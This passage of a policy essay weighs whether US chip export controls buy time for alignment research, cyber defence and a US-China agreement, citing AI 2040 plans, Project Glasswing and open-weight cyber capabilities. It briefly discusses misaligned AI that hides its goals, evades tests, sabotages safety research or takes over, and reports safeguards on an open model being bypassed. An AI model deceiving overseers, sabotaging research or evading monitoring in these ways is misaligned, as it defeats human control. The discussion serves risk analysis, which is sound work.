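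*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, shows a harsher way to deal with domestic competition. As Kokotajlo told Lawfare, companies in the story automate AI research in 2027 and set off an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid self-improvement. In the ending where the leading American company slows down, the government gives it much of its American competitors' compute so that it can go back to a safer design without losing to China. Humans keep control of the AI, but the merger that gives the company room to slow down also concentrates that control in very few people.

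### Plans for spending a lead

Kokotajlo's group returned to the question in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario presented as a recommendation, not a forecast. Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the scenario, had already sorted strategies into lettered categories in a 2025 post. Kokotajlo went through the current set in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

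| Plan | What the United States does | How much time it buys |
|---|---|---|
| D, "do nothing" | Companies race as fast as they can | None |
| C, "burn the lead" | Regulates modestly while still racing China | A few months at most |
| B | Burns the lead and also works to set Chinese AI back, possibly by sabotage | More than C, depending on how far China falls back |
| A | Makes a verified deal with China to slow down | About a decade |
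| S, "shut it all down" | Makes a deal to stop | Open-ended |

Chip controls can help alignment research most under Plans B and C. Under Plan D, nobody uses the lead, so a longer one gives the leader no extra time. Under Plan A, the time comes from the agreement. Kokotajlo limits Plan C to a few months because he assumes the government will not let China win, so a longer lead would raise that limit directly. Using controls to lengthen the lead and then using the lead for alignment research is in effect a mild form of Plan B.

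The most detailed account of how to use a lead is Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen's roadmap for Plan C, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. They call it a very rough draft. They assume that a responsible company is ahead, that its leadership will accept a slowdown of several months, and that American or foreign competitors would overtake it within one to 12 months.

The company first prepares while continuing to scale up its models. Once AI triples the speed of the labour that goes into AI research, the company also starts using AI in earnest for safety work, under close monitoring. It pauses when its systems are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research from people, but it can't yet trust them to do so. It uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy, then hands over the work. It saves the rest of the lead because the AI systems will need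 time to build their successors safely.

Greenblatt and Larsen want the pause to come late because the company then has more AI labour for safety work and its researchers can study systems closer to the ones they fear. This reasoning holds only if the company can keep weaker systems under control in the meantime. One of the exceptions they name bears on chip controls. A company with a large lead can pause early as well as late. This exception would apply if controls turned a six-month lead into an 18-month one and domestic competitors had to follow the same rule.

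They write that the plan's most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI, and that companies will probably behave less sensibly than the plan requires. Even for Plan A, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%, and he and his co-authors see only a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A will happen.

### When the rival slows down too

The table of clocks treats the Chinese lab's date as fixed. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress largely follows American progress, and that slowing the United States therefore slows China too. He now favours introducing domestic regulation first and then inviting China to match it.

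To put this into the example, suppose the Chinese lab slips by k months for every month that the Americans slow down. With controls, the lead that remains after a slowdown of s months is

18 − (1 − k) × s.

If k is zero, slowing by six months shortens the lead by six months. If k is one half, it shortens the lead by three months, and the leader could slow by 36 months with the controls, or 12 without them, before the Chinese lab caught up. If k is one, slowing doesn't shorten the lead with or without the controls, so the controls aren't needed to give the leader room to slow down.

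Greenblatt and Larsen describe a case close to that last one. If American labs are easy to steal from, and Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked models and methods, then slowing down early has almost no downside. American companies could advance at the speed China would manage by itself.

Nobody has a good measurement of k, and it is unlikely to stay constant. Copying can help a lab catch up with the leader but not overtake it. As the gap closes, the follower has to do more of its own research, so k falls and the follower's speed depends largely on its own supply of chips. Controls therefore add less slack than the simple example implies while China is well behind, and more when it is close.

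### How much slack safety needs

Safety work may cost so little that the leader can do it without a longer lead. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated this in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked at the main American safety bills of the time, which require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models can help with mass-casualty attacks, and report dangerous results.

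Alexander estimated the cost of testing from the budgets of two non-profits that already do it, METR and Apollo Research, which he put at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a next-generation model. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would be a bigger burden than the tests, and suggested about 1% in all. He added perhaps another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits. A total of about 2% would reduce an American advantage of ten times China's compute to about 9.8 times.

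Alexander also equated a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, a drop in the ratio from 10 to 9.8 shortens the lead by three to six days. He acknowledged that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such rules. One rule that adds 10% to training costs would shorten the lead by 15 to 30 days. Ten of them, compounding, would shorten it by five to ten months.

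Alexander cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the chip sales to China then under discussion would cut the American advantage from between ten and 30 times to about two. By the same arithmetic, a drop from ten to two would shorten the American lead by eight to 17 months, about 80 times as much as the safety rules would. He finds it odd that some opponents of safety regulation who warn of losing to China support the sales.

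Alexander's estimate weakens one argument for the controls, even though he supports them. If complying with the bills he assessed were all that alignment required, a six-month lead would be many times longer than the leader needed, and another year would add nothing. But the bills mostly require companies to disclose and test, not to set aside months for research. Kokotajlo compares safety to seat belts and airbags, which add to the price of a car, and thinks the extra resources needed for aligned AI will include time. He doubts that anyone can build an aligned superintelligence at full speed.

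Slowing AI research itself causes a much longer delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) models Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to help build the next one. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying out, would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. All these figures are medians with wide ranges.

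In the running example, a delay of up to five months does not fit within the three months a single American company has to spare. If the rule binds every American company, the delay barely fits within a six-month lead but easily fits within an 18-month one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States already has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, though he thinks Anthropic's idea of sufficient care is still badly inadequate. The controls matter most for middling measures like this one, which take months rather than days.

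### How much a year could achieve

People also disagree about whether a few months or a year of extra research would be enough. Amodei believes that spending "even an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks very low risk requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international deal. Kokotajlo considers three months absurdly short and one year probably too short. He doubts that even a decade would be enough if people alone did the research.

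His main reason is that some failures stay hidden. An AI system that understands its situation and has the wrong goals may behave well until it no longer has to, in which case developers cannot find and fix every fault through repeated testing. He also expects that methods will change on the way to superintelligence, and that a developer will have to stop and redo a training run several times. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the more pessimistic possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research in which each step depends on the one before, so that adding researchers cannot shorten it.

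Someone unsure which of these views is right should still care about a year of delay. If the extra time that alignment needs could be anything from one month to ten years, with each doubling equally likely, six extra months would be enough with a probability of 37%, and 18 months with a probability of 60%. The 12 months from the controls therefore add up to 23 percentage points. A single company with three months of slack has a 23% chance of having enough time, with or without the controls. If alignment instead needs between five and 20 extra years, as the pessimists fear, neither six nor 18 months is enough, and the extra year gives the leader nothing except more time to reach an agreement.

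This calculation optimistically assumes that the leader uses its whole lead and recognises when its system is safe. The pressure of a shrinking lead may push a company to decide after six months that its system is safe.

### When a year is most useful

The value of a year of research also depends on when it falls. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the 2023 proposals to pause AI had made little sense to him, because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive much, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, and he considers them an almost endless source of insight.

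His argument has some historical support. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on and worked mostly on theory and small-scale tests. More years of that work might have produced little of what they now use. The argument is weaker for research that doesn't need a model. An early year was worth as much as a late one if alignment takes decades of thought in which each step builds on the last.

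The replies to Amodei mostly accept that time is useful now but dispute how much he asks for. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and negotiate. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Mowshowitz doubts the premise that careful operation plus moderate caution can make the risks very small. If he is right, a year of the same kind of work would reduce the risk by less than Amodei expects.

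Other writers would also save the time for later. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* describes an imaginary responsible developer, Magma, that scales aggressively until AI has more than tripled the speed of AI software research. Until then, Magma spends most of its safety effort on warning others of the risks, tightening security and preparing to have AI do safety research. It considers a long coordinated pause only after that point, which is close to Greenblatt and Larsen's timing.

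If they are right, a delay that nobody uses in 2026 is not yet wasted, because what matters is the size of the lead when the leader wants to use it. But a lead is hard to preserve, because the follower keeps copying and a theft could erase much of it. The controls may also take effect too late. Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If that date is right, the 21 months of delay that strict enforcement might produce by 2030 could not help with the pause that Greenblatt and Larsen have in mind.

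### Time, compute or judgement

AI systems that do alignment research could make a short pause more useful. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, treats such automation as very important because safety progress takes time and developers may not have enough time. Kokotajlo's hopes for a decade-long slowdown rest on the same idea. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could solve the alignment problem in a few years.

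The limits on these AI researchers would depend on the kind of work. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes Greenblatt and Larsen's plan as relying on building tests and improving methods against them. Greenblatt and Larsen consider it relatively easy to test whether monitoring and other restraints would contain an AI system, because that only requires an estimate of what the system can do. When a test can show whether a fix has worked, a developer can make progress by running more agents and experiments, so compute limits the work more than calendar time does.

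Chip controls do little about that limit. They may leave American companies with more chips, but the companies don't have to use them for safety. A company could get the same benefit today by moving chips from capability work to alignment work.

Other safety research is harder to automate because its answers are hard to check. Greenblatt and Larsen worry most that AI systems will be too weak at this kind of open-ended, conceptual work to take it over from people. To test for this, they suggest having experts verify a model's work, or making a model forget a known idea and seeing whether the model can rediscover it. They also warn that a misaligned model could sabotage safety research without its developers noticing.

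The hidden failures that worry Kokotajlo are also hard to check for, because a model that conceals its goals will pass a test for concealment if it can recognise the test. Much of this work still needs people to decide what to measure and whether to believe the result. Greenblatt and Larsen expect the same limit during their pause. They think that beyond some point, smarter AI systems would not speed up the research, because the company would have to hold them back until its staff understood what they had done.

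Calendar time may keep its value because researchers cannot read and judge many more experiments in a month than they could a year ago, even though agents can run more. If judgement is the scarce input, a leader that slows by six months gives its researchers six more months to judge results, which extra chips would not. The argument would fail if models learned to judge research well, and AI has overtaken people in many skills within a year or two.

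### Safety work in Chinese laboratories

For the rival, the benefit depends on how Chinese labs use the extra time. They can read another year of published research, but they may not apply it. Greenblatt and Larsen expect competitors to adopt an alignment method if it takes few resources, and to skip it if it takes many and they are racing hard. They also think a trailing lab might fail to apply an exported method properly, although they warn that a leader could use this as an excuse for not slowing down.

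Chip scarcity slows safety experiments, which need chips too, but it may not reduce the total amount of safety computing a lab does before it reaches a dangerous capability. Suppose a lab needs a fixed amount of compute to reach that capability and always spends 5% of its chips on safety. If controls halve its supply, it does half as much safety computing each month but takes twice as long to reach the capability. It therefore does the same amount of safety computing in total, and its staff have twice as long to think. If better methods reduce the compute needed in the meantime, total safety computing falls somewhat.

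The result changes if scarcity lowers the 5%. A lab that is short of chips and trying to catch up has a reason to cut work that does not improve its next model, and it might skip tests to release sooner. But a lab that has given up on reaching the frontier first has less reason to hurry. Alexander says China is having its own debate about whether prioritizing safety would mean losing to America, and thinks American caution could strengthen the Chinese side that wants to put safety first.

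Nobody appears to have measured how much compute or staff time Chinese labs give to alignment, or whether the share fell after October 2022, so the evidence can't settle which of these possibilities is right. Scarcity could explain the weak safeguards that American government testers found in a DeepSeek model, but so could low priority or a lack of regulation. It would be more informative to compare Chinese labs that have many chips with labs that have few, or the same lab before and after a new restriction. Until someone does, how much the rival's extra 12 months could help alignment research is unknown. Neither supporters of the controls, who may expect Chinese labs to use the time, nor critics, who may expect scarcity to have made their systems less safe, can take their view for granted.

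## Testing whether the delay gives defenders more time

Alignment researchers have to finish before the first dangerous system exists, but many defenders only start once it does. A browser maker can use the leader's newest model to search its own code for flaws, and it needs to fix them before criminals or hostile governments get a comparable model. In the running example, suppose the American lab shares its model only with defenders, and does so immediately, while the Chinese lab publishes its own model as soon as it catches up. Defenders then have six months without controls and 18 months with them, so they gain the full 12 months of delay even if the American lab never slows down.

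In 2025 Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called this kind of interval an "adaptation buffer". The first lab to reach a capability pays a great deal for it, but the cost then falls quickly and others follow. Toner argued that governments will struggle to stop that spread and should use the time before it to prepare. The length of the buffer depends on two dates:

window = first date on which anyone offers the capability without effective limits − date on which defenders get it.

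Chip controls can postpone only one of the events that might end the defenders' window, the release of a Chinese model. They give defenders no extra time if an American company publishes an equally capable model first or a thief leaks one. The hacking capabilities that appeared in 2026 provide the first good evidence on a separate question, how much defenders achieve in the time they have.

### The first months of Project Glasswing

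On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that maintain widely used software access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in that software. The 12 named launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 unnamed organisations also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

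Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them as serious.

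Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. By late May, human reviewers had checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious and found that 91% were real and 62% were in fact serious.

Few of these flaws had been fixed. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post on a security mailing list, quoted the totals for 22 May: Anthropic had privately reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects and knew of 97 fixes, or about 6%. Anthropic explained that maintainers usually have 90 days to prepare a fix, that most of that time had not yet passed, and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. It also acknowledged that the reports were overloading people and that some maintainers had asked it to slow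 down.

Companies fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic security product patched more than 2,100 flaws using a weaker, publicly available model. Open-source projects therefore seem to have been short of people to check and repair code, and a model that is better at finding flaws does not fix that shortage.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

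Schneier was right about the low number of fixes and the missing details, though secrecy is normal while a flaw is unfixed. He was partly right about the model's quality. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates finding a flaw from building a working attack on it. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of building attacks, and put Mythos seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a range of three to 13 months.

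The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Glasswing brought a surge in spending, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its clearer advantages were fewer false alarms overall and better judgement of which flaws mattered. Both save reviewers' time, which was the scarce resource.

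### What the public records show

Mosk (2026) tested the effect of Glasswing in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, using records that Anthropic does not control. Software makers and researchers list flaws in an international register, usually when a fix is ready. Each entry gives the date, the affected product and the severity. Mosk collected all 176,384 entries published between January 2024 and October 2026, added 720 that appeared only in China's national database, and matched them with catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

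The main comparison is between 13 firms with access to Mythos and 267 Chinese firms, from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from its models since September 2025, so none of them could get access. Mosk measured how much each group's disclosures changed after the launch and attributed the difference to access. This assumes that disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same percentage rate in both groups. Two checks supported the assumption, as the groups had not diverged significantly in the months before access, and the analysis found no effect when it used a pretend launch date in April 2025.

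Firms with access increased their disclosures by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, adding about 36 flaws per firm each month to the 29 they had been publishing. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. The firms' own security teams found about eight times as many flaws as before and accounted for at least a third of the increase.

The rest came largely from outside researchers, many of them newcomers. But established researchers who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They had no access to Mythos and apparently moved to software where they did not have to compete with it. Some of the benefit therefore reached software from companies outside the programme, although part of the 57% decline may continue an earlier trend.

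Some of the monthly averages behind these results appear below. Oracle was not a named launch partner, and Huawei could not join.

| Flaws published per month | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Oracle | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Huawei | 19 | 16 | 12 |

Disclosures were highest in the last period, so the large software makers had not run out of flaws to fix after five or six months. More time before attackers got a similar model would have let them fix more.

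Mosk also checked whether repair slowed down. The Zero Day Initiative, an independent programme, records when it tells a vendor about a flaw and when the vendor ships a fix. Vendors with access took no longer to ship fixes than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Distributors of the Linux operating system still passed on half of the fixes within a day.

These measures cover only disclosed flaws, and the partners had found far more, 10,000 in all. The main estimate is about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, disclosing all 10,000 would take 21 months. The comparison is rough, because the 10,000 came from about 50 partners and companies often fix flaws in their internal systems without a public record. Still, it suggests that a large backlog of flaws was waiting to be fixed, as Anthropic had said.

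The results on attacks are harder to interpret. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. But the number of flaws that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month across all the firms. If disclosures double from 380 to 760 and attackers still exploit 6.5 of them, the share halves without any fall in attacks.

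Mosk therefore concludes that attackers were not using most of the extra flaws, and that publishing them did not visibly help attackers. Whether the fixes prevented later attacks is unknown. Attackers had largely prepared their summer tools before April, and the counts are too small to rule out an increase in attacks smaller than a doubling. Most of the evidence also predates the spread of comparable models, so it cannot show how well the repaired software withstood attacks that used them.

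### How far to trust the estimate

Anthropic chose the 13 firms, and they are much larger than most of the Chinese ones. When Mosk limited the Chinese group to 27 well-known technology companies, the increase fell from 120% to about 90%. Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to the government within two days and limits what they may share abroad. Tightening those rules in April could have created a false effect, but Chinese firms published more flaws in their own products after the launch, and more independent researchers received credit for finding flaws in Chinese products.

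Russian firms add almost nothing to the evidence. Mosk included nine of them in one test and the estimate did not change, but together they had published only ten flaws in the whole period.

A comparison with 26 large firms outside China gives an increase of only about 40%. Part of the difference is timing. Mosk ended this comparison in May, before Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access and before disclosures rose most. The comparison group also seems to include firms that had Mythos. Mosk counts Cloudflare and Oracle among the 26, but Anthropic's May update describes Cloudflare's results with Mythos. Coopersmith, an Oracle engineer, wrote that the update also identifies Oracle as a partner. If both firms were using Mythos by then, the 40% estimate is too low.

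The 120% may overstate the effect of Mythos alone, because American firms could also use other new models that Chinese firms could not, including Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Which American model was responsible matters little for judging the value of a window. A bigger limitation is that the records end with the vendor's fix and do not show whether users installed it.

### When the window closed

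How much time defenders have depends largely on how quickly open-weight models improve. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The US government's testing centre CAISI judged its hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Ten days later, Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had caught up with frontier models.

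That was premature in the case of Mythos. Mosk cites one government-run test of how well models build working attacks, on which Mythos Preview scored 57 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on short tasks and just under seven months behind on simulated attacks that take many steps. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, which is what Toner calls a buffer. It also warns that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the results do not carry over to other capabilities.

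GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos. Z.ai announced it on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index of hacking ability and Mythos Preview scored 165, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, and its GPT-5.5, from April, scored 162.

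In late September, Anthropic researchers accepted that comparable models "have now arrived". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. If the window ran from the launch of Glasswing to the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, it lasted just under five months, or a few weeks longer for the partners with early access.

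Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag than AISI did, but the two were measured at different times. AISI measured the lag at the date of release, while Epoch AI measured it in October, when GLM-5.3 was almost two months old. GLM-5.3 was roughly four to six months behind at its release, so the longer lag doesn't mean that Chinese labs had fallen back. According to Epoch AI, open models' overall capability has trailed by a similar amount since January, four months on average.

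By October the best American models had reached 171 on the same index, which opened another window for whatever they can do that GLM-5.3 cannot. A steady delay in Chinese models lengthens every such window, so defenders benefit each time.

### Between a fix and its installation

Attackers can also work backwards from a published fix to find the flaw, then attack users who haven't yet installed the update. That used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes and from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

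Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do the same. They gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of compute per version, and no safeguards stopped it. Setting up the experiment cost more than $100,000. A similar effort against Google's Chrome failed.

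In the most recent cases, the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw after the researchers reported it, which should make the method harder to repeat.

This changes how defenders should use the delay. If a company fixes a flaw two months before attackers get a capable model, most computers will have the fix by then, but a fix released a week after they get one may itself help them attack. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, but Ament and colleagues needed less than two days to develop an attack. A longer delay would give software makers time to change how they release fixes and to clear the backlog. Hospitals and small firms, which often update slowly, would have longer to catch up.

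### October and the argument that April would have been fine

In October 2026 software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used products that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mentions flaws in the software-development platform GitLab and reports that security response teams were under strain. The surge in disclosures began about two months after the release of GLM-5.3. That timing fits the fear that open models would cause trouble, but defenders with better tools would produce the same surge, because disclosures are mostly evidence of people finding flaws.

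Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He expected more security incidents, but as an existing trend speeding up. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached about the same capability, and that more than a month after its release there was little public sign of new harm. He concluded that people who had predicted a disaster were on course to be wrong.

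By 30 October he still largely stood by the argument, but wrote that he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also pointed out that there are steps between a flaw and actual harm. For example, an attacker who can exploit a browser still has to get victims to visit a particular website and then profit from what that yields.

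Lambert's evidence cannot settle what an open release in April would have done. GLM-5.3 reached the public after the largest software makers had spent about five months repairing their products with Mythos. We would expect a calm September if the capability was never very dangerous, but also if the delay had given software makers enough time for repairs. It would be more informative to compare attacks after August on software whose makers had access to Mythos with attacks on similar software whose makers did not. If the second group suffered much more, an open release in April would probably have been harmful.

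Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* contrasts criminal hacking with an AI takeover, where waiting for evidence would be folly because a hostile superintelligence would hide until it could win. Hacking becomes visible while it is still limited, so society can respond after the first losses. That is another reason to value each month of preparation less, though some victims respond slowly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports one critic's reply that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

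Delaying open models also hurts defenders. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to the same article. Firms without access to the restricted American models may depend on open ones to check their own code, so a longer delay would make them wait longer for those tools. Giving more defenders early access to the restricted models, as Anthropic began to do in June, would address this.

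### How much of the window came from chip controls

Defenders had five months because Anthropic restricted Mythos and no Chinese lab could match it sooner. Without the restriction, the Chinese lag would have protected nobody, since attackers could have used the American model. If Chinese labs had not been behind, the restriction would have achieved little, because one of them could have published an equivalent in April. The five months therefore can't be divided into fixed shares for each cause.

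The defenders' window also depended on OpenAI. It released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, 16 days after Glasswing launched, with limits on risky cyber uses. An unrestricted American release would have ended much of the window that spring, regardless of the chip controls.

Nobody appears to have estimated how much shorter the window would have been without the controls. If the controls delayed GLM-5.3 by two months, then without them defenders would have had three months instead of five, and if the delay was five months or more, they would have had no window. The controls probably had some effect, given that about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

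But Chinese labs may have depended on American models for other reasons. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from two American models. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If the researchers are right, Z.ai could not have built that model before the American ones were available to copy, however many chips it had. Restricting Mythos would then have both kept the original from attackers and delayed the copy.

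A full year's delay, which stricter controls might produce from 2027 on, would have lengthened the window before Chinese labs had an equivalent model from five months to 17. Criminals would have waited less, because the best American open-weight model is only about three months behind the best Chinese one overall. If hacking skills follow the same pattern, the public would have had an equivalent after about eight months.

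To see what the extra time might be worth, suppose defenders fix a tenth of the remaining dangerous flaws each month and programmers add no new ones. After five months, 59% of the flaws would remain, compared with 43% after eight months and 17% after 17 months. The rate is invented, and the real gains would be smaller because new code brings new flaws. But the disclosure figures suggest that such gains were still available when the window closed.

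Those gains would count mostly toward V, because Mythos itself had prompted the patching and a longer delay would have let it continue. But some of the work depends on the rival's models arriving. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four allies, called on organisations to act about a week after GLM-5.2 came out. A comfortable lead might have postponed that call and some of the preparation.

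The value also depends on how restricted access works in practice. A Lawfare commentary doubted that limiting such models to a government-approved group for 90 days would achieve much, and proposed that officials first measure how many serious flaws each new model uncovers and whether vendors fix them. Mosk's results suggest that the firms with access benefited considerably. Whether 90 days is enough depends on how quickly flaws can be fixed, and the May backlog suggests that volunteers need longer.

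### Biology

Patching is unusually well suited to a short window because each fix is useful by itself and easy to copy, and the model that finds a flaw also helps to fix it. Defences against an engineered disease take longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, faster than any vaccine before them, and it took most of another year to give half the world's people a first dose. Improving ventilation in public buildings or setting up a network to detect new pathogens in sewage can take many years.

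AI can speed up the design of a vaccine or a test, but factories and clinical trials still need time, so a few months of early access for selected laboratories would achieve less than Glasswing did. The window may also be a different length in biology. AISI is cautious about extending its results to other capabilities, so the lag in hacking is a poor guide to when an open model could give dangerous biological help.

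One more year could still be enough for some measures. Many companies that make DNA already screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a government could require the rest to do so. It could also buy masks and other protective equipment. These steps depend more on a decision and money than on research, so an unused year would not bring them about. In the earlier sum, their value belongs to p × U.

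The earlier exposure calculation applies to slower defences, such as detection networks and spare vaccine factories. A year's delay shortens the exposure if governments are already building these defences. If they wait for a first scare before they start, the delay postpones the exposure without shortening it.

A year without exposure could be worth more in biology than in computing, because an epidemic can kill millions of people before anyone has a remedy. Chinese open-weight models may add to that danger. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the same comparison. But as with hacking, American open-weight models could end the protection from the delay well before the year was up.

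## Testing whether the delay helps an agreement

Patching a browser or screening DNA orders helps regardless of what Beijing decides. An agreement needs both governments, but it could bring far more time than the delay. Plan A, the verified deal that Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend, would provide about a decade, and they put the chance of something like it at 5% to 20%. If chip controls changed that chance by a few percentage points, their effect on diplomacy could matter more than the year of delay.

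Suppose the chance of an agreement is q₁ with the controls and q₀ without them, and the agreement is worth D. Then

value of the delay through diplomacy = (q₁ − q₀) × D.

The contribution to an agreement can be negative, whereas for alignment research and societal defences the worst case was roughly zero, if nobody used the time. If the controls raise the chance of an agreement from 10% to 15%, they add 5% of D, and if they lower it to 5%, they subtract the same amount.

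### Leverage and its opposite

A government whose companies are short of chips has something to gain from a deal. The United States could offer chips, or access to data centres, in return for limits on Chinese AI development and inspections to check them. A country that is behind also gives up less by stopping, because it was not about to win. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* supports this view and recommends combining talks on specific risks with maximum pressure. It argues that the smaller the gap, the more easily China can use AI to threaten the United States.

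The opposite argument is that no major power will sign a deal that fixes it in second place, and that each new control convinces Beijing that Washington wants to keep China there. A deal also requires each side to trust the other to keep to it. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* therefore recommends reassuring Beijing that the United States does not intend to undermine the Chinese government's authority at home, which could give Chinese leaders more room to take precautions with AI.

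Some of the distrust has little to do with chips. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the American author recalls mentioning to a Chinese counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this had not ended well for the Soviet Union.

Both arguments can be right, since a shortage can make China want a deal more and trust it less. If the United States uses the controls as leverage and lifts them in exchange for an agreement, Chinese labs get more chips and the delay shrinks. An estimate that adds the value of that agreement to the full value of a year's delay is therefore too high.

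### Time to catch a cheat

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines when two AI powers can safely hold back together. Its example is Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Both countries gain by holding back together, but only while each still has time to respond if the other secretly advances. Racing is also stable, because a country that holds back alone is exposed and gains nothing by it, so a deal that would benefit both may never happen.

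The paper's condition for countries of equal capability can be extended to a leader and a follower. Suppose that a 24-month lead would be decisive, that a deal freezes both countries' capabilities, and that a country that cheats gains one month on the other for each month of secret work. With the six-month American lead from the running example, the United States would need 18 months of secret work to reach a 24-month lead. China would need 30, because it would first have to make up the six months.

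| | Time China has to catch American cheating | Time the United States has to catch Chinese cheating |
|---|---|---|
| No controls, six-month lead | 18 months | 30 months |
| Controls, 18-month lead | 6 months | 42 months |
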